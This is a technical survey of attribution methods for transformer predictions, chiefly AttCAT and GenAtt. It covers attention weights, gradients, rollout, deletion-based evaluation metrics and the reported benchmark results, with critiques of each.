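# Combining attention weights with gradients to explain transformer predictions: AttCAT, GenAtt and when the combination helps

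## Attention, gradients and what an attribution map claims

A transformer is a neural network that treats its input as a collection of pieces, such as words or image patches. It passes information between them through attention, a learned rule for how much each piece takes from every other. Most current language models and many image classifiers are transformers. An attribution map is one way to explain a single prediction of a transformer, by giving each piece of the input a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the output.

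Researchers have built attribution maps from attention weights, which show how strongly tokens draw on one another, and from gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to small changes inside the network. Some methods multiply the two. AttCAT weights gradient-based scores of token features by attention, and GenAtt multiplies each attention map by its own gradient and carries the result through the layers. Researchers disagree about whether the multiplication helps, and some hold that a corrected gradient is enough without attention. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing where each signal goes wrong.

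### Inside a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or fragments of words. Vision transformers get their tokens by cutting the image into patches, as the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (Karim and Wildes, 2023) explains. Each token enters the network as a vector of $d$ numbers, and the vectors for $n$ tokens form a matrix $X$.

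The working part of a layer is the attention head. Three learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value, giving $Q = XW_Q$, $K = XW_K$ and $V = XW_V$. The head then computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key measures how well they match. The softmax turns each row of matches into non-negative shares that sum to 1, and the share $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight with which token $i$ reads from token $j$. Token $i$'s output is the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ of the values. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there because long vectors produce large dot products, and large dot products push the softmax into a region where its gradient nearly vanishes.

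A token can influence the output by two routes. Its content passes along the value path, scaled by the attention weights, and it helps set those weights through the queries and keys. An attention map shows the weights but not the content they scale.

A layer runs several attention heads in parallel, joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. The model of Vaswani and colleagues has eight heads in each of six encoder layers, so a single input produces 48 attention matrices in the encoder, and getting a single attention map requires choosing how to merge them. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both the attention step and the feed-forward network have a skip connection, which adds the step's input to its output so that a token's earlier content is kept alongside the new information. Layer normalization then shifts and rescales each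 token's vector to a standard mean and spread.

Transformer classifiers often add an extra token, [CLS], that doesn't represent any word or image patch. By the last layer, [CLS] has collected information from the other tokens, and the classifier uses only its final vector. Explaining the prediction means tracing what information reached [CLS] and identifying which part of it affected the class score.

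### Input-times-gradient

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define an attribution as a vector $\phi$ with one signed entry for each input feature. The function $f$ that it explains is the score of one particular class, usually the logit, which is the raw score before the softmax converts scores to probabilities. Most of the methods they survey aim for completeness, meaning that the entries add up to the change in output between a reference input $x'$ and the actual input $x$:

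$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

So an attribution map is a fairly strong claim about how a specific quantity divides among the inputs, for a specific class and relative to a specific definition of "absent".

Input-times-gradient is about the cheapest method that attempts this. It multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

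When a token is a whole vector, one sums this product over the vector's coordinates to get a score for the token.

The method is exact for a linear function. For example, $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ has derivatives 3 and −2. At the point $(2, 1)$, multiplying them by the inputs gives attributions of 6 and −2, which sum to the output, 4. Each attribution is also how much the output would drop if the corresponding input were set to zero.

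The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ outputs 1 at $(1, 1)$ and 0 when both inputs are absent, so the inputs clearly affect the output. But the function is flat at $(1, 1)$, so both derivatives are zero, and so are both attributions. This is called saturation, and it arises whenever the inputs provide more evidence than the prediction requires. Removing one input at a time also misses the effect, since either input alone keeps the output at 1. Integrated Gradients fixes this case by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input. The slope here is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 afterwards, so each input gets one half, and the total matches the change in output. The method takes more computation because it needs one backward pass per step, typically 20 to 300 of them according to Sarpong and Commey.

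Input-times-gradient can also overstate the total. On Sarpong and Commey's running example $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, it gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2 when the output is only 1. Transformers contain many such products, because an attention head multiplies weights by values and both depend on the input. The method is complete for any function whose output scales in proportion to its input, such as a network of linear layers and rectifiers with no constant terms. Sarpong and Commey write that it is complete only for linear functions, which is slightly too strict, but real transformers don't meet the broader condition either.

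### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention weights resemble an attribution map because they are non-negative and sum to 1, and the model already computes them. Three papers from 2019 tested whether it is valid to read them that way. All three studied text models from before transformers became dominant, mostly recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and then apply attention to the resulting hidden states.

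Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argue that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance, and a different attention distribution should produce a different prediction. To test the first of these, they compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when one word is removed. They held the attention distribution fixed while computing the gradients, so the gradients excluded the effect of changes in the attention weights. Agreement was weak with a recurrent encoder. The rank correlation with gradients, where 1 is perfect agreement, was about 0.4 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences, and around 0.1 on a newsgroup task. Replacing the recurrent encoder with a simpler one that handles each word separately raised these correlations to 0.69 and about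 0.65.

For the second requirement, they shuffled the trained weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within a small tolerance. Both methods often left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original attention was concentrated on "waste", but an alternative concentrated on "was" gave the same score. Diabetes diagnosis from hospital notes was an exception, because a few telltale words mark the positive cases and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

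Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention correctly ranks the inputs to the attention layer by importance, ignoring earlier computation. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Removing the highest weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, which supports the claim. But in 84 to 90 percent of documents, neither removal changed the decision of their main recurrent models.

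Their second experiment tested a hybrid of attention and gradients. They removed items in order until the decision flipped, using four rankings: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and by the product of that gradient and the weight. A good ranking needs few removals. Attention beat random order but did much worse than the gradient. In all 16 models with a contextual encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. The product often did slightly better than the gradient. GenAtt later used this product as its building block, and these results suggest a modest benefit, since most of the improvement over attention came from the gradient and the weight added a little. In models with no encoder, attention was as good as the gradient or better, and the product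 was again often ahead. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) repeated the removal test on an ordinary recurrent network with similar results, though on question answering the attention ranking flipped decisions quickly.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and adjusted them separately for every example, so no trained model had produced those alternatives. It is also unsurprising that many weightings give the same output when a binary classifier reduces some 179 words to one number, and the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

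Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

- They froze attention to uniform weights and retrained. On two news datasets accuracy barely moved (an F1 score of 0.964 against 0.960 on one of them), so those tasks can't settle anything. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
- They retrained the model from different random seeds to see how much attention varies with no adversary at all. On the sentiment sentences it varied little. For negative diabetes cases it varied a lot, which makes the alternative weights found there less impressive.
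- They handed the trained weights to a simpler network that handles each word without context. On diabetes this network scored 0.753 with the borrowed weights, 0.699 with weights that it learned for itself and 0.404 with uniform ones.
- They trained a whole model to match the original's predictions while moving its attention as far away as it could.

The last test produced adversarial models that predicted about as well as the originals, so Jain and Wallace's concern remains. But the models' attention diverged less than the per-example search had suggested, and it usually guided the simple network poorly. With the adversary's weights, the network scored 0.503 on diabetes and 0.700 on film reviews, compared with 0.905 on film reviews with the original weights. The exception was anemia, where the adversary's weights worked as well as the originals. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations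 from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later tried to extend the trained adversary to question answering and to inference between sentences, but could not get it to produce different attention on those tasks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which reflects what the model did. An attribution map is presented as a faithful explanation. On faithfulness, they conceded that their own results are a reason for caution for anyone seeking the one true explanation of a prediction, so the two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest.

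It is uncertain how far these results carry over to transformers. Serrano and Smith noted that multi-headed attention and self-attention, in which tokens read from one another, might behave differently. But the results do give a reason for concern. Attention did best when each vector still represented a single word and worst when an encoder had already mixed the words together, which a transformer does again at every layer.

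### Rollout

Rollout is an attempt to undo that mixing using attention weights alone. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, start from the skip connection. If a layer adds what its tokens read to what they already had, the new representation is roughly $(W + I)$ times the old one, where $W$ is the attention matrix averaged over heads and $I$ is the identity. Rescaling so that rows again sum to 1 gives one matrix per layer, and multiplying these matrices gives the rollout through $L$ layers:

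$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}.$$

The matrix product adds up every path from an input token to a final one, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows for a [CLS] token two layers up. Suppose that in the second layer [CLS] attends only to token $a$, and that in the first layer $a$ puts 0.8 of its attention on token $b$ and 0.2 on itself, while [CLS] attends only to itself. Second-layer attention attributes everything to $a$. Rollout attributes 0.5 to [CLS] itself, 0.3 to $a$ and 0.2 to $b$, because part of the information that [CLS] receives from $a$ came from $b$.

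Abnar and Zuidema tried this on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They scored each word by replacing it with an "unknown" token and recording the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with those scores and rollout had 0.71. The gain is large, but the model is small and the task is a single clean one. On DistilBERT, a pretrained language model fine-tuned for sentiment, they compared against input gradients instead and found almost no gain, with correlations of 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout over 100 samples. These low correlations show that the attention and gradient rankings were nearly unrelated, but not which of them is wrong.

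Rollout weights all heads equally, gives the skip connection a fixed half share, and omits the values and the feed-forward layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states evolve. Abnar and Zuidema were themselves cautious about rollout, and ended their paper by suggesting a method that adjusts attention weights with gradients.

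### Why neither signal seems enough

Attention weights don't depend on the class being explained. If a picture contains a cat and a dog, the weights are the same for the cat score and the dog score, and so is the rollout. The weights are also never negative, so a word that lowers the predicted class's score can look the same as one that raises it. Finally, they leave out the value vectors they multiply. Suppose [CLS] gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, but at full weight the first token's value would raise the class score by 0.1 and the second's by 5. The contributions are then 0.09 and 0.5, so the attention map ranks the two tokens in the wrong order.

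A gradient is class-specific and signed because it is the derivative of a chosen output, but it describes only an infinitesimal change. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual complaints about gradients in image models: they measure local sensitivity, they can vanish or saturate, and they get noisy in the early layers. Transformers have all of these problems too. In addition, the softmax flattens as one weight approaches 1, and layer normalization distorts the backward signal. Hybrid methods combine gradients with attention weights in the hope that each supplies what the other lacks. That hope is reasonable, but it needs testing because multiplying two flawed scores can also compound their flaws.

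### How researchers score the maps

Nobody has the true attribution to compare a map against, so the tests are indirect. The most common test, deletion, removes tokens or patches in order of their scores, reruns the model after each step, and plots its accuracy or its confidence in the class against the fraction removed. When the highest-scoring pieces go first (also called positive perturbation), a good map makes the curve drop sharply early on, so a low area under the curve is good. A high area is good when the lowest-scoring pieces go first (negative perturbation), because the prediction should stay stable through many removals. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pieces first, so a high area is good.

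Text papers often report two summary numbers for the highest-first order. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of the predicted class on the full input, and $p(x^{(k)})$ for the probability after removing the top $k$ percent of tokens. AOPC, short for area over the perturbation curve, is the mean drop in probability:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \text{mean of } \; p(x) - p(x^{(k)}),$$

with the mean running over test examples and usually over several values of $k$. High is good. The log-odds score replaces the difference with the logarithm of a ratio:

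$$\mathrm{LOdds} = \text{mean of } \; \log \frac{p(x^{(k)})}{p(x)}.$$

Lower log-odds scores are better, and a good map's score is clearly negative. Despite the name, the score uses a ratio of probabilities, not odds. AOPC and log-odds can rank methods differently. If one map lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3 and another lowers it to 0.03, their drops are 0.6 and 0.87, but their log-odds scores are −1.1 and −3.4. AOPC can increase only slightly more once the probability is near zero, whereas driving a few examples almost to zero greatly improves a method's log-odds score.

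Image maps can also be evaluated with the segmentation test, which compares the map with a human-drawn outline of the labelled object. A threshold turns the map into a foreground region, and pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the region and the outline agree. Intersection over union divides the area they share by the total area they cover, and its average over foreground and background, or over classes, is the mIoU. Average precision scores the ranking of the pixels without fixing a threshold. Higher is better for all three. However, the outline marks only the object, and the model may have used other parts of the image. If a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful map of its predictions will score badly.

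## AttCAT: the case for weighting feature attributions by attention

AttCAT (attentive class activation tokens) takes a gradient-based score for each token and weights it by attention. Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *AttCAT* for text classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained transformer encoder whose base version has 12 layers. They motivate it with three criticisms of the methods available at the time.

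### Three complaints about earlier methods

Attention weights ignore the size of the vectors they scale. In Qiang and colleagues' example, "I like this movie", the word "like" matters most to the positive prediction because its weighted vector is the largest.

Qiang and colleagues' second complaint is that most methods leave out the skip connection. They cite a study of BERT by Lu and colleagues, who found that information passed through the skip connection about three times as often as through the attention heads. If so, a map based on attention alone misses most of the information flow. Qiang and colleagues' claim that current techniques don't consider the skip connection at all is too strong, since rollout adds the identity matrix to represent it. But rollout gives the skip connection a fixed share of one half, and a ratio of three to one would call for about three quarters.

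The third complaint, from Qiang and colleagues, is that gradient methods miss interactions between tokens because they score each feature independently, using the derivative of the output with respect to that feature. Attention weights exist for every pair of tokens, so they seem a natural source of information about these interactions, but a deletion score alone isn't enough to establish that multiplying by them adds that information.

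AttCAT is meant to address all three. A layer's output vectors have magnitudes and already include what came through the skip connection. Their gradients make the attribution specific to a class and give it a sign, and the attention weights are supposed to add the relations between tokens.

### From Grad-CAM to CAT

The gradient half of AttCAT comes from Grad-CAM, a method for explaining convolutional networks, an older family of image classifiers. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each a grid of numbers for how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the class score $y_c$ with respect to every entry of a feature map $A^k$ and averages over positions, which gives one weight for the whole map. It then adds up the maps with those weights and sets negative values to zero:

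$$w_k^c = \text{mean over positions of } \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k}, \qquad \text{Grad-CAM}_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The result is high wherever the image contains patterns that raise the class score.

Qiang and colleagues keep the idea of multiplying features by gradients but change two things. They don't average the gradients over positions, so each token has its own. They also keep the negative values, because they want to know which tokens count against the class. With $h_i^\ell$ for the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, the class activation token is

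$$\mathrm{CAT}_i^{\ell} = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i^{\ell}} \odot h_i^{\ell},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This is input-times-gradient with a hidden vector in place of the input. For example, if a token's vector is $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and its gradient is $(0.3, 0.4, -0.2)$, the products are 0.6, −0.4 and −0.1. They sum to 0.1, so the token slightly favours the class.

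The justification relies on the last layer, $L$. If the class score were a linear function of the final token vectors, $y_c = \sum_i w_i \cdot h_i^{L}$, the gradient for token $i$ would be $w_i$, and the tokens' scores would sum to $y_c$. Real class scores aren't linear in the hidden vectors, especially in the early layers, so CAT has the same problems with saturation and overcounting that input-times-gradient has in other settings.

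### Adding attention and summing over layers

AttCAT multiplies each layer's CAT score by the token's attention weight, averages over the $H$ heads and sums over the $L$ layers:

$$\mathrm{AttCAT}_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{m=1}^{H} \alpha_i^{\ell,m} \, \mathrm{CAT}_i^{\ell}.$$

CAT is computed from the output of the whole layer, so it is the same for every head, and averaging over heads only averages the attention weights. As in rollout, every head counts equally, whether or not it affects the class.

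AttCAT sums scores over layers because each layer adds information from other tokens to what a token already holds, which the skip connection carries forward. After the last layer, a token therefore contains its original representation plus one set of interactions per layer, and Qiang and colleagues score every layer to cover them all. Rollout multiplies across layers, which they found left almost nothing of the scores from the earlier layers, so they chose a sum.

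AttCAT's total scores can rank tokens, but they aren't attributions in the strict sense of shares of the prediction that add up to the output. Each layer's CAT scores are already meant to account for all of $y_c$, so adding 12 layers counts it up to 12 times, even before attention rescales the scores.

AttCAT also credits everything at position $i$ to token $i$, although the deeper vectors contain content from other tokens. This is a fair approximation if most of a position's content came through its own skip connections. But the attention factor is harder to reconcile with the second complaint. It scales the token's whole output vector, including the part that bypassed attention in that layer, so a token with a small attention weight loses credit for content it carried forward itself.

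### Reading the sign

A positive AttCAT score means the token supports the class being explained, and a negative score means it counts against that class. Attention weights can't be negative, so within each layer the sign comes from CAT.

Qiang and colleagues show this with "I do not like this movie", which BERT classifies as negative. "Not" gets the highest score, 0.72, and "like" gets the lowest, −0.37. In a longer review, AttCAT and a rival method, Transformer Attribution, both picked out "boring" and the two halves of "didn't", but only AttCAT marked "like" and "really" as evidence against the negative classification. Raw attention fell largely on punctuation and words such as "overall".

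For the short sentence, some layer scores have the opposite sign to the word's total. "Not" counts slightly against the negative class in the third layer, and "like" counts in favour of it in the fifth. The first two layers, which the gradient has to travel furthest back to reach, supply nearly half of the total for "not" and about three quarters of the total for "like".

In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) give a counterexample in which AttCAT missed the importance of "slow" in "It is very slow", which BERT had classified as negative. They were promoting a successor to AttCAT, and Qiang and colleagues were promoting AttCAT itself, so the examples each group chose are weak evidence.

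### What the formulas leave open

Reimplementing AttCAT from the formulas requires two decisions. The easier one is how to turn a vector into a number, since Qiang and colleagues call CAT the token's impact score, but their formula gives as many entries as the token's vector has. Summing the entries is the natural choice because it gives the dot product in their linear justification, and Han and colleagues write that sum explicitly. Averaging gives the same ranking. Taking the vector's length would lose the sign.

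It is harder to decide which attention weights belong to token $i$. Each weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ involves a pair of tokens, but the AttCAT formula has only $\alpha_i$, described as "the attention weights of the i-th token". That could mean the attention from [CLS] to token $i$, the average attention from all tokens to token $i$, or the attention from token $i$ to all tokens. Under the last interpretation, the weights would have no effect on the ranking. They always sum to 1 for each token, so averaging them gives every token the same factor and produces the same ranking as CAT.

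The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a single layer has three tokens, [CLS], $a$ and $b$, and CAT scores $a$ at 0.4 and $b$ at 0.3. [CLS] assigns attention weights of 0.2 to itself, 0.2 to $a$ and 0.6 to $b$. Both $a$ and $b$ assign 0.1 to [CLS], 0.8 to $a$ and 0.1 to $b$.

| Attention weight used | Weight for $a$ | Weight for $b$ | AttCAT for $a$ | AttCAT for $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What [CLS] reads from the token | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
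| Average that all tokens read from it | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Average that the token reads from all | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Later work hasn't settled on one reading of AttCAT's formula. *Contrast-CAT* uses "the averaged attention" of the token without specifying the average. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) combines attention with gradients in a related way, and its formula specifies the weight with which [CLS] attends to the token, averaged over heads. Hartog, Krüger and colleagues (2024), in *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI*, reimplemented AttCAT for a model of chemical toxicity and gave the attention weights and the features the same two indices. Their model has 512 features per token and at most 175 tokens, so the two arrays have different shapes and the product isn't defined as written.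 The notation in *AttCAT* itself also changed, from an entry-by-entry product in the anonymous submission to a plain dot in the published version.

Qiang and colleagues released their code, which has to fix both choices to run, and Han and colleagues used it for their comparisons. *Focused learning by antibody language models using preferential masking of non-templated regions* instead describes an AttCAT analysis of an antibody classifier with code adapted from a third group's work. The paper justifies choosing AttCAT over attention or feature attribution alone on the grounds that it combines features, gradients and attention. Qiang and colleagues make the same argument, but the people who accept it may not all be computing the same thing.

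### The last layer

A BERT classifier reads only the final vector of [CLS]. The final vectors of the other tokens feed into nothing, so changing them can't change the class score:

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i^{L}} = 0 \quad \text{for every token } i \text{ other than [CLS]}.$$

CAT and AttCAT are therefore zero in the last layer for every word of the text, whatever the attention weights are. This is awkward for the derivation, which starts from the effect of each token's final vector on the output. In a [CLS] classifier, the linear formula holds only trivially, with a zero coefficient for every word. All the useful information comes from the layers below, where a token's vector can still affect [CLS] through attention.

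The heat map for "I do not like this movie" is consistent with this. In the row for the last of BERT's 12 layers, every entry rounds to 0.00, and in the row before it, no entry is larger than 0.01. Qiang and colleagues attribute the fading scores to mixing, which gives deeper vectors more context and makes them more alike. Mixing may account for the gradual decline, but it isn't needed to explain the last row.

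[CLS] scores 0.00 in every row, including the last layer, where it should be able to have a nonzero score because the whole gradient goes through it. Perhaps the paper's code treats special tokens separately, or perhaps normalization made the values too small to print.

### Deletion tests on BERT

Qiang and colleagues tested AttCAT on six classification datasets. Four involve sentiment: SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, and IMDB, Yelp and Amazon contain longer reviews. In MNLI the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in QQP it judges whether two Quora questions mean the same. The researchers used 2,000 random examples each from Amazon, Yelp and IMDB and the full test sets of the others. To compute AOPC they deleted the highest-scoring tokens, and to compute log-odds they replaced those tokens with a padding token. They did this in steps of ten percent and averaged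 the results.

The AttCAT paper compares its method with six outside baselines. Raw attention and rollout use only attention. Grads uses the gradients of the last layer's attention weights, and AttGrads multiplies attention weights by their gradients in all layers. The other two use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance scores back from the output under rules that preserve their total. PartialLRP applies it only to the last layer. Transformer Attribution, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, applies it to every layer and combines the scores with gradients of the attention weights. The table compares AttCAT with the best-performing baseline in each case.

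| Dataset | AOPC, best baseline | AOPC, AttCAT | Log-odds, best baseline | Log-odds, AttCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.354 (Transformer Attribution) | 0.371 | −1.038 (Transformer Attribution) | −1.319 |
| IMDB | 0.421 (Transformer Attribution) | 0.528 | −2.137 (Transformer Attribution) | −3.671 |
| Yelp | 0.439 (AttGrads) | 0.473 | −2.508 (Transformer Attribution) | −3.169 |
| Amazon | 0.418 (PartialLRP) | 0.457 | −2.019 (PartialLRP) | −2.332 |
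| MNLI | 0.159 (AttGrads) | 0.164 | 0.114 (AttGrads) | 0.008 |
| QQP | 0.145 (Transformer Attribution) | 0.139 | 0.113 (AttGrads) | 0.073 |

AttCAT wins 11 of the 12 comparisons, but its margins are very uneven. Its AOPC is a quarter higher than Transformer Attribution's on IMDB and about five percent higher on SST2, but on MNLI it is higher by only 0.005. On QQP, AttCAT loses to Transformer Attribution and ties with rollout for the lowest AOPC among the outside methods. *AttCAT* reports no error bars, as its submission checklist confirms, so the smallest gaps are hard to interpret.

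I would not put much weight on the log-odds results for the two sentence-pair tasks either.

Every method in the experiment scored above zero on both, so replacing the tokens it ranked most important with padding tended to raise the model's confidence in its prediction. Since no method found the words that mattered, the experiment provides little evidence about which method finds them best.

Han and colleagues independently reran the original code on their own samples, and their results broadly support the sentiment findings. AttCAT again scored well above Transformer Attribution on IMDB, with an AOPC of 0.644 against 0.458, and it also led on Amazon and SST2. On Yelp the two were nearly level, with Transformer Attribution ahead on AOPC (0.473 against 0.470) and AttCAT ahead on log-odds. On AG News, where the model sorts news stories by topic, Transformer Attribution did better on both measures,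 with an AOPC of 0.347 against 0.289. AttCAT's advantage therefore seems real for sentiment but doesn't extend to every kind of classification.

Han and colleagues also included TIS, which masks sets of tokens and measures how the output changes. With BERT, TIS had a higher AOPC than AttCAT on Amazon, Yelp and SST2 but a lower one on IMDB. Its AOPC was higher on all four datasets with RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, and lower on all four with the smaller DistilBERT. TIS is slow, taking about 23 seconds per SST2 sentence in their timing, whereas AttCAT needs only one backward pass.

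### Class specificity

A good map for the positive class should differ from one for the negative class. To test this, Qiang and colleagues ranked each text's tokens once for the predicted class and once for another class, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, counting a low value as good. Tau is normally 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

AttCAT had the lowest scores of any method on five of the six datasets, between 0.008 and 0.023. Transformer Attribution ranged from 0.043 on IMDB to 0.339 on MNLI, and PartialLRP scored above 0.85 on all six, so its maps hardly depend on the class. On QQP, again the exception, AttCAT scored 0.349, worse than AttGrads (0.198), Transformer Attribution (0.222) and Grads (0.236). Qiang and colleagues don't explain why.

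The formula for this test compares lists of token positions sorted by score, when it should compare the rank that each token received. Suppose the order is token 2, token 1, token 3 for one class and the reverse, 3, 1, 2, for the other. Tau should be −1, but comparing the lists of positions gives +1/3. For longer texts, opposite rankings give a tau close to zero on average, just as unrelated ones do. A value near 1 still shows that a method ignores the class, but the difference between 0.02 and 0.12 means little.

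Passing the test also doesn't make a map faithful, since random scores would pass. Han and colleagues used the same definition, and in their experiments a ranking by the gradients of the attention weights scored below 0.05 on all four sentiment datasets. But its AOPC on Amazon was 0.061, compared with 0.527 for AttCAT.

### Finding answers in a passage

SQuAD is a question-answering dataset in which the answer is a short span of a given passage. Qiang and colleagues counted how many tokens of the correct answer were among the 20 with the highest scores, for BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. AttCAT beat raw attention and rollout, the only other methods in their chart. Its best average was 2.33 out of a possible 3.72 answer tokens on the first version of the dataset, and 2.10 out of a possible 3.84 on the second.

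This result is weaker evidence than the deletion tests. The test gives a map credit only for marking the answer, even if clues elsewhere in the passage led the model to it. The model's structure may also favour gradients. BERT-style question answering scores each token as a possible start or end of the answer, using that token's final vector alone. If the output being explained is the score of the chosen start token, the last layer's gradient is nonzero only for that token. A gradient method can then identify part of the predicted answer directly, which attention weights can't do.

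### Tests on molecules

Chemists can write the same molecule as many different strings of characters, and explanations of a model's prediction should agree across those strings. Hartog and colleagues tested whether they do, using models that predict whether a molecule causes mutations and eight explanation methods, including CAT and AttCAT. The explanations differed significantly between strings for the same molecule, and models with random weights showed similar variation. Hartog and colleagues suspect that the explanations reflect how the string splits into tokens more than what the model has learned. The problem affected the methods generally, so it isn't a reason to prefer attention or gradients alone, but it is a reason against treating an AttCAT explanation for a molecule as a finding about chemistry.

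### Missing baselines

Qiang and colleagues' third complaint is about gradient-based attribution of individual features, but they don't compare AttCAT with any outside method of that kind. Grads and AttGrads use gradients of attention weights, not of token features. The only feature-gradient method in the comparison is CAT, which they built themselves as a version of AttCAT without attention. They did not include Integrated Gradients, the standard remedy for saturation. AttCAT beats attention and relevance propagation, but the comparison doesn't test whether it would beat a well-made gradient method.

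GenAtt is missing too. Qiang and colleagues cite the paper that introduced it and object that Transformer Attribution can't handle some architectures, such as those in which text and image tokens attend to each other. Chefer, Gur and Wolf had designed GenAtt a year earlier to remove that limitation. GenAtt also combines attention with gradients, which made it AttCAT's closest rival. Han and colleagues left out both GenAtt and Integrated Gradients, so their rerun doesn't provide the missing comparisons.

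## GenAtt: the case for weighting attention by its own gradient

GenAtt multiplies each attention map by the gradient of the class score with respect to that map. This gives each pair of tokens a score, which estimates how much the class score depends on the information token $i$ receives from token $j$. GenAtt then combines these scores across layers to trace them back to the input. AttCAT instead takes gradients with respect to token features and uses attention as a separate weight, so it gives one score per token in each layer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, designed GenAtt to work on any transformer, including models in which text and image tokens attend to each other.

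The gradient of an attention weight contains the information that the weight itself lacks. A head's output for token $i$ is $O_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, so for a class score $y$

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j, \qquad A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot (A_{ij} v_j), \qquad \text{where } g_i = \frac{\partial y}{\partial O_i}.$$

The vector $A_{ij} v_j$ is what token $i$ received from token $j$, and $g_i$ is the direction that raises the class score. In the earlier example, where [CLS] gave two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the gradients are 0.1 and 5, so the products are 0.09 and 0.5, which puts the tokens in the right order.

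*Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers a looser explanation, that the gradient indicates importance when an activation is small and the activation does when it is large. The formula gives a more definite reason, but it also shows the method's limits. The product is input-times-gradient with the attention weight as the input, so saturation can still make it misleading. The credit it assigns to token $j$ also reflects the token's content but not how queries and keys set the weight.

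### Transformer Attribution and Grad-SAM

GenAtt simplifies Transformer Attribution, which Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) introduced in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Transformer Attribution builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a relevance of 1 on the chosen class and passes it backwards. Each layer divides an output's relevance among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 0.8, they get 0.6 and 0.2, so the total stays the same.

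Transformers cause two problems for this scheme. An attention head multiplies two sets of activations, the weights and the values, and the usual rule doesn't preserve the total there. A skip connection preserves the total but can be unstable. If the two branches hold 100 and −99, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 100 and −99. Chefer and colleagues added a normalization that keeps the total fixed and limits each branch's share. At each attention layer they then multiplied the relevance $R_A$ of the attention map by the map's gradient, set negative products to zero, averaged over heads and added the identity for the skip connection:

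$$\bar{A} = I + \text{mean over heads of } (\nabla A \odot R_A)^+.$$

Multiplying these matrices across layers, as in rollout, gives the final map.

On a set of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, Transformer Attribution reached an mIoU of 61.95, and rollout reached 55.42. Replacing the attention gradient with the attention map itself lowered Transformer Attribution's score to 59.88, and using only the last layer lowered it to 59.93. Chefer and colleagues concluded that most of the advantage came from combining relevance with gradients, since the last layer alone still beat the other methods. GenAtt keeps the gradient and replaces the relevance with the raw attention weights.

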